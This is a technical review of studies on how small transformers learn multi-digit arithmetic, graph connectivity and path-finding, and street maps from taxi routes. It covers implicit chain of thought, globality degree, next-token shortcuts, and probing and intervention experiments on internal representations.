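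The first network was trained only on problems and answers. It got about 81% of the digits right but only about 1% of the whole answers. Training it for 60 passes through the data instead of 13 made no difference, and a 12-layer version did no better. If the errors had been independent, 81% accuracy on eight digits would have made about 18.5% of answers fully right. The actual figure is far lower, as we would expect if the network kept failing at the same positions.

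The second network learned by a method called implicit chain of thought. Its first training examples included the working between the question and the answer. For 12 × 34, the working is 48 + 360, followed by the running sum, 408. After each pass through the data, Bai and colleagues deleted eight more tokens from the beginning of the working, until only the question and the answer were left. As the working got shorter, the network had to do more of the calculation internally. By the end of training, it got all 1,000 test problems right with no written steps.

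Bai and colleagues then worked out how the second network did it. In the first layer, each attention head attends to one digit from each number, and the network stores information about their product at the current position. In the second layer, the heads attend to the earlier positions that hold the products needed for the next output digit.

The hundreds digit of 4,729 × 3,586 depends on 7 × 6, 2 × 8 and 9 × 5, plus a carry. The network reads the digits of the second number in the order 6, 8, 5, 3. It stores 7 × 6 when it reads the 6, and 2 × 8 and 9 × 5 when it reads the 5. After writing the units digit of the answer, it stores 2 × 6 and 9 × 8, which it needs for the carry. The second layer then retrieves all of these products to produce the hundreds digit.

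The network also represented the ten digits internally as the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. Bai and colleagues found no such pattern in the network that had failed.

Changing an early input digit altered the second network's predictions for the middle output digits, as it should, but the first network missed many of these dependencies. Bai and colleagues also used a linear formula to estimate the column total (128 in the thousands column of the example) from each network's internal state. The estimates were much more accurate for the second network.

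### Why ordinary training gets stuck

The first network learned the units, tens and leading digits almost at once, and the hundreds digit later. It never learned the other four. Once it had learned the hundreds digit, those four were the only remaining source of error, so all the training signal concerned them, but the network still did not improve. Bai and colleagues describe this as a local optimum, a state in which no small change to the weights helps much even though a far better set of weights exists.

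The arithmetic may explain why a network would not improve gradually. Suppose it has learned to add only three of the four products in the thousands column. Its output digit is then hardly better than a guess, because the missing product can change the last digit of the total to almost anything. Next-token training gives credit only for the right digit, so this partial solution gets almost none. Abbe and colleagues have argued that a similar obstacle prevents transformers from solving their ring puzzles, where no small part of the input carries information about the answer.

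Bai and colleagues tested their explanation by adding a second training target. At each output position, the network also had to predict the column total, and training penalised it by the square of its error. The new loss was

loss = next-token loss + λ × (average squared error in the column totals),

where λ sets the weight of the second part. The same two-layer network then reached 99% on whole answers without ever seeing any written working. A squared error on the total gives credit for partial progress. If the true total is 128, a network that predicts 104 because it missed one product does better than one that predicts 60, so learning the products one at a time pays off.

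The three two-layer networks shared an architecture, and two of them learned to multiply almost perfectly. A network of that size can therefore solve the problem, and the first one failed because training did not find suitable weights. The 12-layer result supports this explanation, since extra layers add capacity without changing the signal that guides training.

The conclusion covers only four-digit numbers. A longer product needs more partial results, and two layers might not be able to store them all. Using the added loss also requires knowing in advance which intermediate quantity matters, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge.

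Depth does seem to matter for the shallowest networks. A one-layer network cannot store products in one layer and retrieve them in the next. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, a one-layer network scored 0% on five-digit products, whether it wrote the leading digit or the units digit first. Deeper versions scored 79.1% writing the leading digit first and 99.9% writing the units digit first.

That last result is hard to reconcile with the failure of the 12-layer network, because both models were trained on ordinary next-token prediction and produced the units digit first, without intermediate steps. Bai and colleagues themselves cite a two-billion-parameter model that reached 95% accuracy through ordinary fine-tuning. The studies differ in data, model size and training settings, and nobody has compared them directly. Ordinary training can evidently find a solution in some settings, so the obstacle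 is less general than the title of the 2025 paper suggests.

### Which digits come first

In Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, the question is the order in which networks learn the digits.

Accuracy at each position showed that a six-layer transformer trained to multiply numbers of up to 40 digits by a single digit learned from both ends at once. It picked up the units digit quickly while working down from the leading digit. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) saw the same pattern in products of two four-digit numbers, where the model learned the outermost digits first and the middle two last.

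Zhao and colleagues trained networks to add four numbers of up to three digits, as in 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740. People start with the units because the carries run from right to left, but the networks learned the thousands digit first and the units digit last. Writing the answer backwards, as 0471, did not change this order and made learning slower, although it should have helped by making each carry available just before the network needs it.

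Their explanation rests on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The 3 in 349 is a clue to the thousands digit of the answer, because a larger hundreds digit makes a larger total more likely. It gives no information about the hundreds digit of the answer, because the other three numbers are random, so every final digit of the column sum is equally likely whatever the first number contains. Once the carry out of the hundreds column is known, the column sum must lie in a narrower range, and the 3 becomes informative about the hundreds digit too. The network can therefore learn the thousands digit directly from the 3, and learning it lets the network use the 3 to learn the hundreds digit.

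Zhao and colleagues checked this by replacing the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one. With answers written backwards, the network then failed to learn any of the three lower digits, even after hundreds of thousands of training steps. It also failed when the thousands digit was correct but excluded from the training loss, so the random labels did not cause the failure. Models of up to 100 million parameters, and a pretrained model with a billion, still learned the digits from highest to lowest.

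An unusual order of learning is not a failure in itself. The addition networks reached more than 97% accuracy on ordinary problems and 95.17% on four-number sums with the largest possible carries. A network that handles such difficult carries has learned something close to the rule, regardless of how it learned it. Zhong, who worked on the study, therefore goes too far in concluding in a blog post that transformers are not rule learners unless they train on carefully designed reasoning data.

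Sorting provides stronger evidence of harm. Zhao and colleagues trained networks to put four numbers in order, and the networks sometimes produced numbers that were not in the input. For example, a network might turn 6589 and 6682 into 6582 and 6689, swapping their last digits. Every digit in the output comes from the input, but two of the numbers are wrong. The networks had learned to order each digit position more or less separately. These mix-ups occurred in 6.63% of cases when two positions implied opposite orders, and in 3.61% when they implied the same order.

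### Making room for the carry

Satariyan and colleagues found that a change in formatting could make four-digit multiplication learnable. They trained six-layer transformers on a million problems, with answers written in the usual order and no intermediate steps. With no spaces between digits, the network got 1% of whole answers right. With a space between digits, so that 4729 became "4 7 2 9", three networks got 89%, 80% and 78%.

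A transformer predicts each token from the position just before it. In the compact format, the position that holds one output digit must also be used to compute the next one. With spaces, the network predicts each digit at the space before it, where it has no other digit to represent. Satariyan and colleagues think this is why the spaces help. Spaces also give the network more positions in which to compute, and they may help it line up the columns. The experiment does not separate these possibilities. The compact result comes from a single run, although it matches the 1% that Bai and colleagues got in a different network.

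At the space before each output digit, the network's internal states formed a ring, and the position around the ring corresponded to the size of the carry. To check that the network used these states, Satariyan and colleagues took the state at one of these spaces from a problem with a carry of 5 and put it into a problem with a carry of 10 and a column sum as close as possible to the first problem's. In up to 84% of cases, the thousands digit changed to the one that a carry of 5 would give. For the ten-thousands digit, the network first assembled the carry at the neighbouring space and then passed it along. This test does not show whether a space holds the carry itself or the finished column total.

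The remaining errors were mostly in the two middle digits, and nearly all were off by exactly one. A network would make these errors if it used the right method but estimated the carry slightly wrongly. By contrast, the network without spaces never improved on the middle digits during training. A single local accuracy figure would not show this difference between the networks.

### Correct products and a wrong sum

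Kasliwal (2026), in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, let a six-layer network write down its partial products, which the others could not do. For 983 × 43, the network split the numbers into 900 + 80 + 3 and 40 + 3 and correctly worked out all six products: 36,000, 2,700, 3,200, 240, 120 and 9. It then had to add them in one step and wrote 43,992 instead of 42,269.

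The network scored 0.0% on multiplication in this test, but the test had only 25 multiplication problems, too few to show that the network cannot combine correct parts at all. The same network scored 11.2% on a larger set of 1,000, and a network with that accuracy would get none of 25 right about one time in twenty. Kasliwal also generated the answers by sampling at random from the network's probabilities instead of taking the most likely token each time, which adds errors at every step.

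Kasliwal argues that the network fails because adding up to nine numbers at once needs more steps than six layers can provide. The network could add two numbers of up to three digits with 93% accuracy, so Kasliwal proposes having it add the products two at a time and write down each subtotal. This is plausible, and smaller steps helped with division, where accuracy on 25 problems rose from 4% to 56% after Kasliwal changed the written method and the training schedule.

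The size of the numbers could be just as important. The same network got none of 486 four-digit additions right because it had been trained only on additions of up to three digits, and the sum in the example has five. Adding the products in pairs would still require adding 36,000 and 2,700. The depth argument is also hard to reconcile with Satariyan and colleagues' six-layer network, which usually completed four-digit multiplications without writing out intermediate steps. Kasliwal has not yet tried the pairwise version, and a test with small numbers and many terms would be needed to show which of the two problems the network has.

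## Finding paths and cycles in a graph

A network multiplying numbers has to compute partial products that the question does not contain. A graph is a set of points with links between some of them, so a graph puzzle can give the network every local fact it needs by listing the links in the prompt. The answer can still depend on the whole graph, for example when the question is whether a path connects two points.

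### One ring or two

Abbe and colleagues began with graphs of 24 points and 24 random links. After about 2,000 training steps, a transformer was more than 80% accurate at predicting whether two points were connected. But it had apparently learned a shortcut, counting the links at each of the two points. This often gives the right answer because a point with many links is more likely to be connected to any other point.

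Their cycle task removes this shortcut by giving every point the same number of links. The graph is either one ring of 2n points or two separate rings of n points each, with equal probability. The network is given two points and has to answer whether a path connects them. The two points lie n links apart in the single ring and in different rings otherwise.

Abbe and colleagues trained models with 10, 25 and 85 million weights, and the number of steps a model needed to reach 95% accuracy grew roughly exponentially with n. The smallest model's failure to tell one ring of 14 points from two rings of seven was part of this trend.

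### How many links a network has to combine

The smallest interesting case, with six points, shows why the task is hard. The graph is either two triangles or one hexagon. Both graphs have 15 pairs of links, of which six share a point and nine do not, so a network that processes only two links at a time gets no information about which graph they came from. Three links can distinguish the graphs, because the three sides of a triangle form a closed loop and no three sides of a hexagon do.

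For rings of n points, any n − 1 links look the same in both graphs. A network must therefore combine at least n links to get any information about the answer, and a network that has learned to combine fewer does no better than one that has learned nothing.

Abbe and colleagues turn this into a general measure, the globality degree, which an earlier version of their paper called distribution locality. For an input X of N tokens and an answer Y, it is the smallest k for which some set S of k positions satisfies

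I(X_S, H; Y) ≥ 1/Nᶜ for some constant c.

Here X_S stands for the tokens at those positions, H is the number of times each token occurs in the whole input, and I is mutual information. The globality degree is the fewest tokens that a network must consider together, given the overall token counts, to learn anything useful about the answer. The cycle task has a globality degree of at least n, so it gets harder as the rings grow. The random graphs have a much lower globality degree, because the links at the two named points already provide some information about the answer.

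### The theorem and the conjecture

The theorem covers a variant of the cycle task. The graph is one ring of 3n points with probability 2/3 and three rings of n points otherwise, and the task is to determine whether three marked points share a ring. Always answering "yes" is right 67% of the time. Abbe and colleagues prove that, as n grows, gradient descent cannot train a randomly initialised transformer of reasonable size to beat this by any useful margin. The proof assumes that every token can attend to every other, and that training has limited precision or some noise.

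The conjecture is that transformers can efficiently learn to do better than guessing on a task if and only if its globality degree stays constant as the inputs grow. The theorem covers only one direction of this, for one task.

The parity task, which asks whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s, may be a counterexample to the other direction. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) points out that parity has a low globality degree, because the token counts determine the answer, so the conjecture predicts that it is easy to learn. But when Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson trained small transformers on eight-bit strings in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), accuracy stayed between 50% and 59% even on the training examples. This does not cleanly refute the conjecture, because their networks could attend only to earlier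 tokens, as language models do, and the conjecture is about networks without that restriction.

Altabaa and colleagues also found that their transformers could not learn to tell whether a path connects two points in graphs of only eight points. The networks even failed at the simpler task of checking whether the prompt's list contained a given link, though they could learn this once training gave them feedback on every link instead of only on the final answer. Some of the difficulty with graphs may therefore come from how little feedback a yes-or-no answer provides, regardless of how many links the answer depends on.

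### Which written steps help

Letting a transformer write intermediate tokens does not help by itself. Abbe and colleagues extend their theorem to a transformer that can do this but gets feedback only on its final answer. Training would have to find a useful first step, but the feedback does not distinguish useful first steps from useless ones until the whole method works.

Training on the right steps removes the barrier. For the cycle task, the steps trace a path around the ring. Suppose the links are a→x, x→q and q→a, another ring contains t, and the question is whether a path connects a and t. The network writes a, x, q, a and then "no", because it has returned to the start without reaching t. Each step requires finding only one link, and the globality degree of the task with these steps is 3 however large the rings are. Transformers trained this way learned the task easily as n grew.

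Abbe and colleagues trained a network on 24-point graphs in which the walk always took six steps. The network soon made no mistakes on these graphs, but it failed on graphs of the same size that needed 12 steps.

Their remedy is the inductive scratchpad. It suits tasks in which the same rule g produces each state from the question Q and the state before:

s[k] = g(Q, s[k−1]).

The network writes the states one after another, but it can attend only to the question and the latest state when computing the next one. The position numbers also restart, so the latest state is always numbered as if it came directly after the question. As a result, the network's behaviour cannot depend on how many steps it has taken. With this change, the network trained on six steps could do twelve.

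The same method extended addition from 10 digits in training to 18 in testing, and from 4 to 26 when the numbers were written in a less natural way. However, it requires knowing the right states in advance, and the task has to break down into one repeated step.

### Choosing the first step

On the rings, the network has to combine many links to give one answer. The star-graph task in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) requires a whole path. Several arms of equal length lead out from a central point. The prompt lists the links in random order and names the centre and the end of one arm, and the network has to write the path from the centre to that end. Nearly all of the path is easy, because the only real decision is which arm to take.

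Transformers, including a pretrained GPT-2, and a recurrent network called Mamba were trained on 200,000 star-shaped graphs. The networks learned the training examples perfectly, but on new stars of the same shape they found the right path about as often as if they had picked an arm at random, which is 20% of the time with five arms.

The networks had learned how to continue a path but not how to choose one. In next-token training, a network is given the correct second point when predicting the third, so it only needs to find the link leading out of the second point. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer. When they gave a network a random first step, it nearly always followed that arm to the end, whether or not the arm led to the goal.

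This produces a large gap between local and global accuracy without any scattered errors. If each of five arms has four points, a network that guesses the first step but always continues correctly gets 80% of the points right under teacher forcing and 20% of the paths. Detkov and Thomson's networks also learned less when their input showed the correct position after every move.

To choose the first step, the network has to start from the goal and trace the arm back to the centre. One wrong lookup spoils the result, as a missing product does in long multiplication, so getting only some of the lookups right does not help. If the network has to find a sequence of l operations and there are C candidates for each, it may have to search through Cˡ combinations. Bachmann and Nagarajan stress that this problem is different from small errors building up as the model writes. A program that checked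 the output and let the model try again could rescue a model that usually predicts the next step correctly, but this model has not learned to predict the first one.

### Changing what the network has to predict

The simplest fix is to write the path backwards. Only one link leads into each point of an arm, so a network that starts at the goal has only one link to follow at each step. Even networks trained from scratch learned the task this way. Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried "teacherless" training, in which dummy tokens replace the correct earlier points and the network has to predict the whole path from the prompt. This worked on some of the easier stars, where the network learned the points nearest the goal first. On most stars, it could not even fit the training data.

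Training a network to predict several upcoming tokens at each position is a gentler change, because the network still sees the correct earlier tokens. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this on star-shaped graphs with two arms in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*. With half a million training examples, training to predict two tokens ahead raised accuracy from 50% to 100%, even though the network still wrote one token at a time when tested. In a small model, the first layer learned to attend to the goal and the second to find the node before it. On a logic puzzle that asks for true-or-false values satisfying many conditions, training to predict seven tokens ahead raised accuracy from 10.4% to 87.5%.

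Other changes also work, at least on small graphs. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) inserts a later part of the path into the training text as a subgoal before the first step. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports near-perfect accuracy for diffusion models, which can fill in the path in any order. But their training was unstable, because only orders that work backward from the goal give a reliable signal.

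Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, objects that none of these results shows a general weakness in next-token training. Small changes to the data made the task learnable while the network still saw correct earlier tokens. One was to name a random point on the arm as the goal during training, and another was to mix stars with arms of different lengths. Frydenlund argues that these changes supply easier versions of the same problem, from which the network can work up to the full one. The cheat is still available, but it no longer stops the network from learning the task.

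Frydenlund also doubts that the task tests planning. In one experiment, networks had to list the first point of every arm together with the point at its end. They learned to list one set of points in order but usually could not match them with the other, and only four of 80 runs succeeded. Matching the points requires following each arm but not choosing between arms, so following an arm seems to be the hard part. However, all of Frydenlund's methods did worse as the stars gained more or longer arms.

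### Merging paths layer by layer

Transformers can learn to trace long paths with the right training data. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on graphs with one-way links and no loops. Given a start and a goal, the network had to predict the next point on a path between them. Random graphs were poor training data because the goal was usually only one or two steps away, so the researchers built a training set in which every search distance was equally common and shortcuts did not help.

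A six-layer network trained on the balanced set was nearly perfect on graphs of up to 41 points. To see how it worked, Saparov and colleagues changed individual attention weights, recorded which changes mattered, and reconstructed the steps that led to each answer. For each point, the network keeps a set of points reachable from that point, and each layer merges such sets. In the chain A→B→C→D→E, the first merge adds C to A's set and E to C's set, and the second adds E to A's set. Each layer can double the distance covered, so six layers could in principle cover 64 links.

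In practice, the network does not always merge the largest sets available. A network trained on distances of up to 12 also handled 13 and 14, but nothing longer. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points for each graph size, and the share that learned the task fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. Larger networks did not need noticeably less training.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, give one reason why the training data matters so much. They prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can handle paths of up to 3ᴸ links, because each layer can triple the distance the network covers. The network can get training graphs with longer paths right only by using a shortcut, such as counting links, and training on too many of these graphs strengthens the shortcut.

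Ye and colleagues saw this happen in an ordinary two-layer transformer that had to predict, for every pair among 20 points, whether a path connected them. It got nearly every random graph completely right, but almost none of the graphs made of two separate ten-point chains, even though paths in those chains have at most nine links, which is within the limit for two layers. When they removed graphs with paths beyond that limit from the training data, the networks learned the general method. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) also found that transformers handled grids almost perfectly but struggled with separate chains.

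### Looking ahead with and without written steps

Saparov and colleagues' networks could look many steps ahead, whereas Bachmann and Nagarajan's could not choose the correct arm. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (*The Depth Ceiling*, 2026) attribute the difference to the mixture of distances in Saparov and colleagues' data, which let a network learn short searches first and then extend them. They trained each model on stars with arms of a single length and asked only for the first step. The models therefore had no later points to predict and could not use the Clever Hans cheat.

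With the cheat removed, a small transformer trained from scratch still learned only arms of up to three points. Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o reached five after extra training on the task, and GPT-5.4 reached seven from a few examples in the prompt, with its written reasoning switched off. These figures are generous, because a model counts as successful if it does detectably better than chance with at least one number of arms. The cheat therefore cannot fully explain the failure on stars.

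Finding the method seems to be harder than using it. Models trained directly on arms of six, seven or eight points never did better than chance, but GPT-4o trained on five-point arms had some success on arms of up to eight. When a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, was tested on arms longer than those in training, 95% of its wrong answers were points on the correct arm, because it had traced the arm back from the goal but stopped too early.

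When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the path backwards, the models solved arms requiring 20 steps after only 20 training updates. Gradually deleting the written steps, as Bai and colleagues did for multiplication, increased the arm length the small transformer could solve from three points to six on stars with two arms.

Written search is harder on graphs with many branches. Saparov and colleagues trained networks to write a depth-first search, which follows one route until it runs out and then returns to the last point with an untried link. Three layers were enough to learn it on every graph size they tested, but learning still became harder as the graphs grew, and larger networks did not fix this. Each point in Abbe and colleagues' rings has only one way onward, so the network never has to turn back. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) analyses depth-first search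 mathematically and finds that the distance a transformer can look ahead grows exponentially with its number of layers.

Large models that reason in writing do much better than these small networks. None of the five language models that Altabaa and colleagues tested could reliably tell whether two points were connected in large graphs when they had to answer immediately. With written reasoning, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at the largest size, 128, including all the graph tasks.

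## Taxi routes through Manhattan

In the taxi experiments of Vafa and colleagues, the network is trained on millions of rides, each written as a series of turns, and has to infer Manhattan's streets from them. The graph puzzles, by contrast, provide a list of links. If the network sends a taxi down a street that does not exist, it may have learned a bad map, or it may have learned a good map but misjudged the taxi's position. Two research groups have drawn different conclusions about the same network.

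### From taxi records to training data

Vafa and colleagues started with records of New York taxi trips from early 2014, which give each pickup and drop-off point but not the route. They matched these points to a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments, and then generated routes in three ways. The first set follows the shortest path between the two points. The second, "noisy" set also follows shortest paths, but on 50 versions of the map in which random traffic makes some streets slower. Each route in the third set starts at a random intersection, takes random legal turns for up to 100 steps, and has the place where it stops as its destination.

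Each training sequence gives the starting intersection and the destination, then lists the turns as compass directions (north, north-east and so on) and finishes with an end marker. The three training sets contained 2.9 million shortest paths, 31 million noisy shortest paths and 91 million random walks. For each set, the researchers trained transformers from scratch by next-token prediction and kept the best one. The best was a 12-layer network with 89 million weights for shortest paths and a 48-layer network with 1.5 billion weights for each of the other two sets.

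On ordinary rides between pairs of points that had not appeared together in training, 96% to 99% of the networks' complete routes were legal, and the shortest-path network found the true shortest path 97% of the time. At each step, the turn a network rated most likely was legal almost 100% of the time. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained to read information from a network's internal state, identified the taxi's current intersection in 91% to 99% of cases. These rides therefore showed no local-global gap, which is consistent with the networks having learned the map.

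### Why legal turns prove little

Vafa and colleagues use a simple game to show why a high share of legal moves is weak evidence that a model keeps track of the board. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is legal unless its column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, though it keeps no record of the board.

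A better test can draw on the Myhill–Nerode theorem from formal language theory, by which two states are different if some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other. That sequence may be long. If a column holds 1,000 discs, a column with 400 discs and one with 401 allow the same moves until someone has dropped 599 more into each, so a test that looks one move ahead will almost never detect the difference.

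In the taxi data, the state consists of the current intersection and the destination. Many intersections allow the same turns, so a network could predict legal turns without representing exactly which intersection the taxi has reached.

### The compression and distinction tests

Suppose two taxis are heading for the same hotel. One has gone north, north, east, and the other has gone east, north, north. Both are now at the same corner, from which a taxi can go north or east. The rest of the journey depends only on the corner and the hotel, so a network that has learned the map should allow the same continuations after either route.

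In the compression test, the researchers give the network the first of two routes and sample 30 complete continuations, leaving out any turn with a probability below 1%. They then give it the second route and check whether every turn in those continuations still has a probability above 1%. If any turn falls below that, the pair fails. For example, the network might give north 60% and east 40% after the first route, but north 99.5% and east 0.5% after the second. Its most likely turn, north, is legal both times, so it passes the next-turn test, but it fails the compression test if any sampled continuation begins with east.

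The distinction test uses routes that lead to different states. Suppose a third taxi, also heading for the hotel, has stopped one block away, at a corner where north and east are again the legal turns. From the first corner, a taxi can go north and then east. From the third taxi's corner, the next street up is one-way westbound, so "north, east" is illegal. The network should allow "north, east" after the first route and rule it out after the third. The test gives two scores:

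distinction recall = the share of continuations that truly separate the two states which the network also treats as separating them

distinction precision = the share of continuations that the network treats as separating the two states which truly do so

Both tests are necessary. The random disc player treats every board alike, so it would get a perfect compression score but a distinction recall of zero.

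| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | almost 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | almost 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | almost 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk network told different states apart almost perfectly but treated the same state consistently only half the time. The other two did badly on both tests. The content of the training data probably matters more than the amount, because the noisy-path network was the same size as the random-walk network and processed more tokens, about 8.4 billion against 4.7 billion, yet did worse. Random walks include every legal turn at every corner, whereas shortest paths rarely include a turn away from the destination. The distinction test is therefore harsh on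 the two shortest-path networks, since it penalises them for giving almost no probability to legal but pointless turns.

The compression test is also strict because it requires many correct predictions in a row. If each of the 30 continuations has 60 turns, the network has to get 1,800 predictions right. If its errors were independent, it would need to be right on 99.96% of them to pass half the time. When Vafa and colleagues lowered the threshold from 1% to 0.01%, the random-walk network's compression score rose from 0.50 to 0.79, and its distinction scores stayed at 0.97 or higher. At a threshold of 0.0001%, compression reached 0.99, but distinction recall fell to 0.11 because almost any turn now counted as valid. They concluded that none of the networks had a coherent map at any threshold, which is true by their definition, but the random-walk network looks much better at 0.01% than at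 1%.

Sampling ten continuations instead of 30 raised the shortest-path network's score only from 0.10 to 0.14, so the number of continuations checked does not fully explain its failure.

### A map drawn from the networks' routes

Vafa and colleagues then tried to draw the map that each network's routes implied. They generated routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections and traced them on a map that showed only the real intersections. If a turn matched a real street, they drew that street. If it did not, they invented a street, within a length limit, that made sense of as many of the following turns as possible. Although this method favoured the networks, the random-walk network's map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above others.

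A network with a good map might make scattered errors in its routes, and a map redrawn from those routes might look equally bad, so they ran a control. To match the random-walk network, where about 20% of routes were invalid, they took correct routes and changed one random turn in 20% of them. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one. Scattered errors, the first of the three possible causes of a local-global gap, therefore do not explain the strange streets.

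However, the control changes only one turn at random, so it does not rule out errors that come from losing track of the car's position. A driver with a perfect map who made this mistake would give directions that suit some other corner, perhaps for several turns in a row. The drawing method would then invent a street leading to that corner.

MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* (2024) described the result to the public as a neural network giving near-perfect driving directions without an accurate internal map.

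### Detours

The networks' weaknesses had practical consequences. In the detour test, the network proposes a turn, and with a fixed probability the researchers replace it with a random legal one that still allows the taxi to reach its destination. The table shows how many routes were valid at each detour rate.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
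| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

A shortest-path ride has about 38 turns on average. If researchers replace 1% of turns with detours, about 68% of these rides will have no detour. The network trained on shortest paths completed 69% of rides in this test, so it seems to have failed almost every time a detour pushed it off its route, whereas a person with a street map would look up a new one.

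The random-walk network performed well until half of its turns were detours. When the researchers chose the legal turn with the lowest predicted probability for each detour, instead of a random one, the network still completed 93% of rides at a detour rate of 50%, but only 51% at 75%.

### Othello and seating plans

Vafa and colleagues also applied their tests to two existing networks that predict moves in the board game Othello, one trained on championship games and the other on computer-generated games. Both did similarly well on the usual measures, such as predicting legal moves. But the compression score, which here compares different openings that lead to the same board, was 0.00 for the championship network and 0.98 for the other. When the researchers replaced 10% of the moves with random legal ones, the championship network completed 5% of games legally and the other completed 97%.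 Championship games cover few of the possible positions, much as shortest paths cover few of the possible routes.

The third domain was a logic puzzle for large language models, in which three people sit in three seats. The state is the set of seating plans that the statements so far allow. "Ann is in seat 1" and "Bob is two seats from Ann" leave the same single plan as "Ann is in seat 1" and "Carl is in seat 2", so a model should give the same answer after either pair when asked whether a further statement could be true.

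GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the statements fixed the whole plan, but its compression score was 0.21. Each test compared the model's answers on five further statements, and a single disagreement meant failure. If the disagreements were independent, a score of 0.21 would mean agreement on about 73% of the individual statements, which is better than the score suggests but still poor. The best of the eight models, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion weights, scored 0.53 (the claim in the paper's text that none scored above 0.40 is wrong). These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

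### Looking inside the random-walk network

All these tests use a network's output to infer what it has learned. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) instead examined the internal states of the 1.5-billion-weight random-walk network.

They first looked for a representation of each intersection by averaging the network's internal state over rides that passed through that intersection and subtracting the overall average. This gave a list of 1,600 numbers, which can be thought of as a direction in a 1,600-dimensional space. To find the taxi's position on a new ride, they checked which intersection's direction best matched the network's state. In the 18th layer, this method was at least 90% accurate for 99.6% of the intersections.

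The same representations encoded which turns were legal. When Beckmann and colleagues fed an intersection's average state directly into the network's output step, the turns with more than 1% probability were exactly the legal ones for 99.4% of intersections. They also trained a classifier to predict the next intersection from the network's state and a given turn. It was right for 89.2% of legal turns at intersections left out of its training, so the network had encoded most of the connections between streets as well.

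A researcher may be able to read a fact from a network's state even if the network doesn't use it. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) report in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* that they could extract the board position from their chess networks, but that in most of these networks it had no causal role in predicting the next move.

Beckmann and colleagues therefore tested whether changing the represented position changes the route. They picked two intersections that are each one turn from the same destination but need different turns to reach it. With the taxi at the first, they subtracted the direction representing that intersection from the network's state and added the one representing the second. If the network uses its map, it should choose the correct turn for the second intersection. It did so in 93% of 200 cases, compared with none when they left the state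 alone and 8% when they used random intersections. Over a larger set of cases, the edit worked more than half the time for 94% of the 4,202 intersections they could test.

The network also encodes the direction of the destination in a separate part of its state, which favours turns that lead towards it. When Beckmann and colleagues removed this part, more than 99% of turns were still legal, but the network reached destinations 18 to 32 turns away only 23% of the time, down from 94%. Choosing legal turns and reaching the destination are thus partly separate abilities, and a test of legal turns measures only the first.

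### How a network with a good map makes illegal turns

Although the network's map is good, it still produces illegal turns, which Beckmann and colleagues attribute to interference between the stored intersections. The network stores 4,516 intersections using 1,600 numbers, with most of the information in about 244 dimensions. The intersections' directions therefore overlap, which researchers call superposition. The average angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour's is 48 degrees.

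With an angle of 48 degrees, a signal of strength 100 for the true intersection also registers as about 67 for the neighbour. If random noise adds 40 to the neighbour's reading and nothing to the true one, the neighbour's reading is higher, 107 to 100. A signal of 500 would register as about 335 for the neighbour, and the same noise would raise that only to 375. So the network is most likely to confuse two intersections when its signal for the taxi's position is weak.

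Most confusions between intersections do no harm. The network tends to represent intersections with the same legal turns by similar directions, so a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection is usually legal at the right one too. The network also uses the positions it recorded on earlier turns, which often corrects the error. When Beckmann and colleagues erased those records on rides of about 30 turns, their success rate at identifying the taxi's current position fell from 99.8% to 14.8%.

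The signal weakens on unusual rides. Training rides typically started 9 turns from their destination, but the 6,400 pairs of points in the map-drawing test were typically 32 turns apart. This produced many positions where the taxi had made at least 60 turns and still had at least 20 to go. Such positions make up 0.1% of all positions in ordinary rides and 5.4% in the map test, but 57.4% of the failures in which a taxi left the streets.

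Several interventions support this account. Weakening the position signal and adding noise made a healthy network choose illegal turns. On rides that were about to go wrong, removing the noise cut the probability of an illegal turn by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure. Strengthening the correct position after every turn raised the share of rides that stayed on real streets in the map test from 91.5% to 97.3%.

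Interference between overlapping directions does not explain every failure. In 29% of the illegal turns, the strongest wrong intersection had almost no overlap with the true one, so the position signal had broken down more generally. This share was 49% in the detour test. Supplying the correct position raised success in the detour test only from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score only from 0.52 to 0.69.

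### What the reply changes

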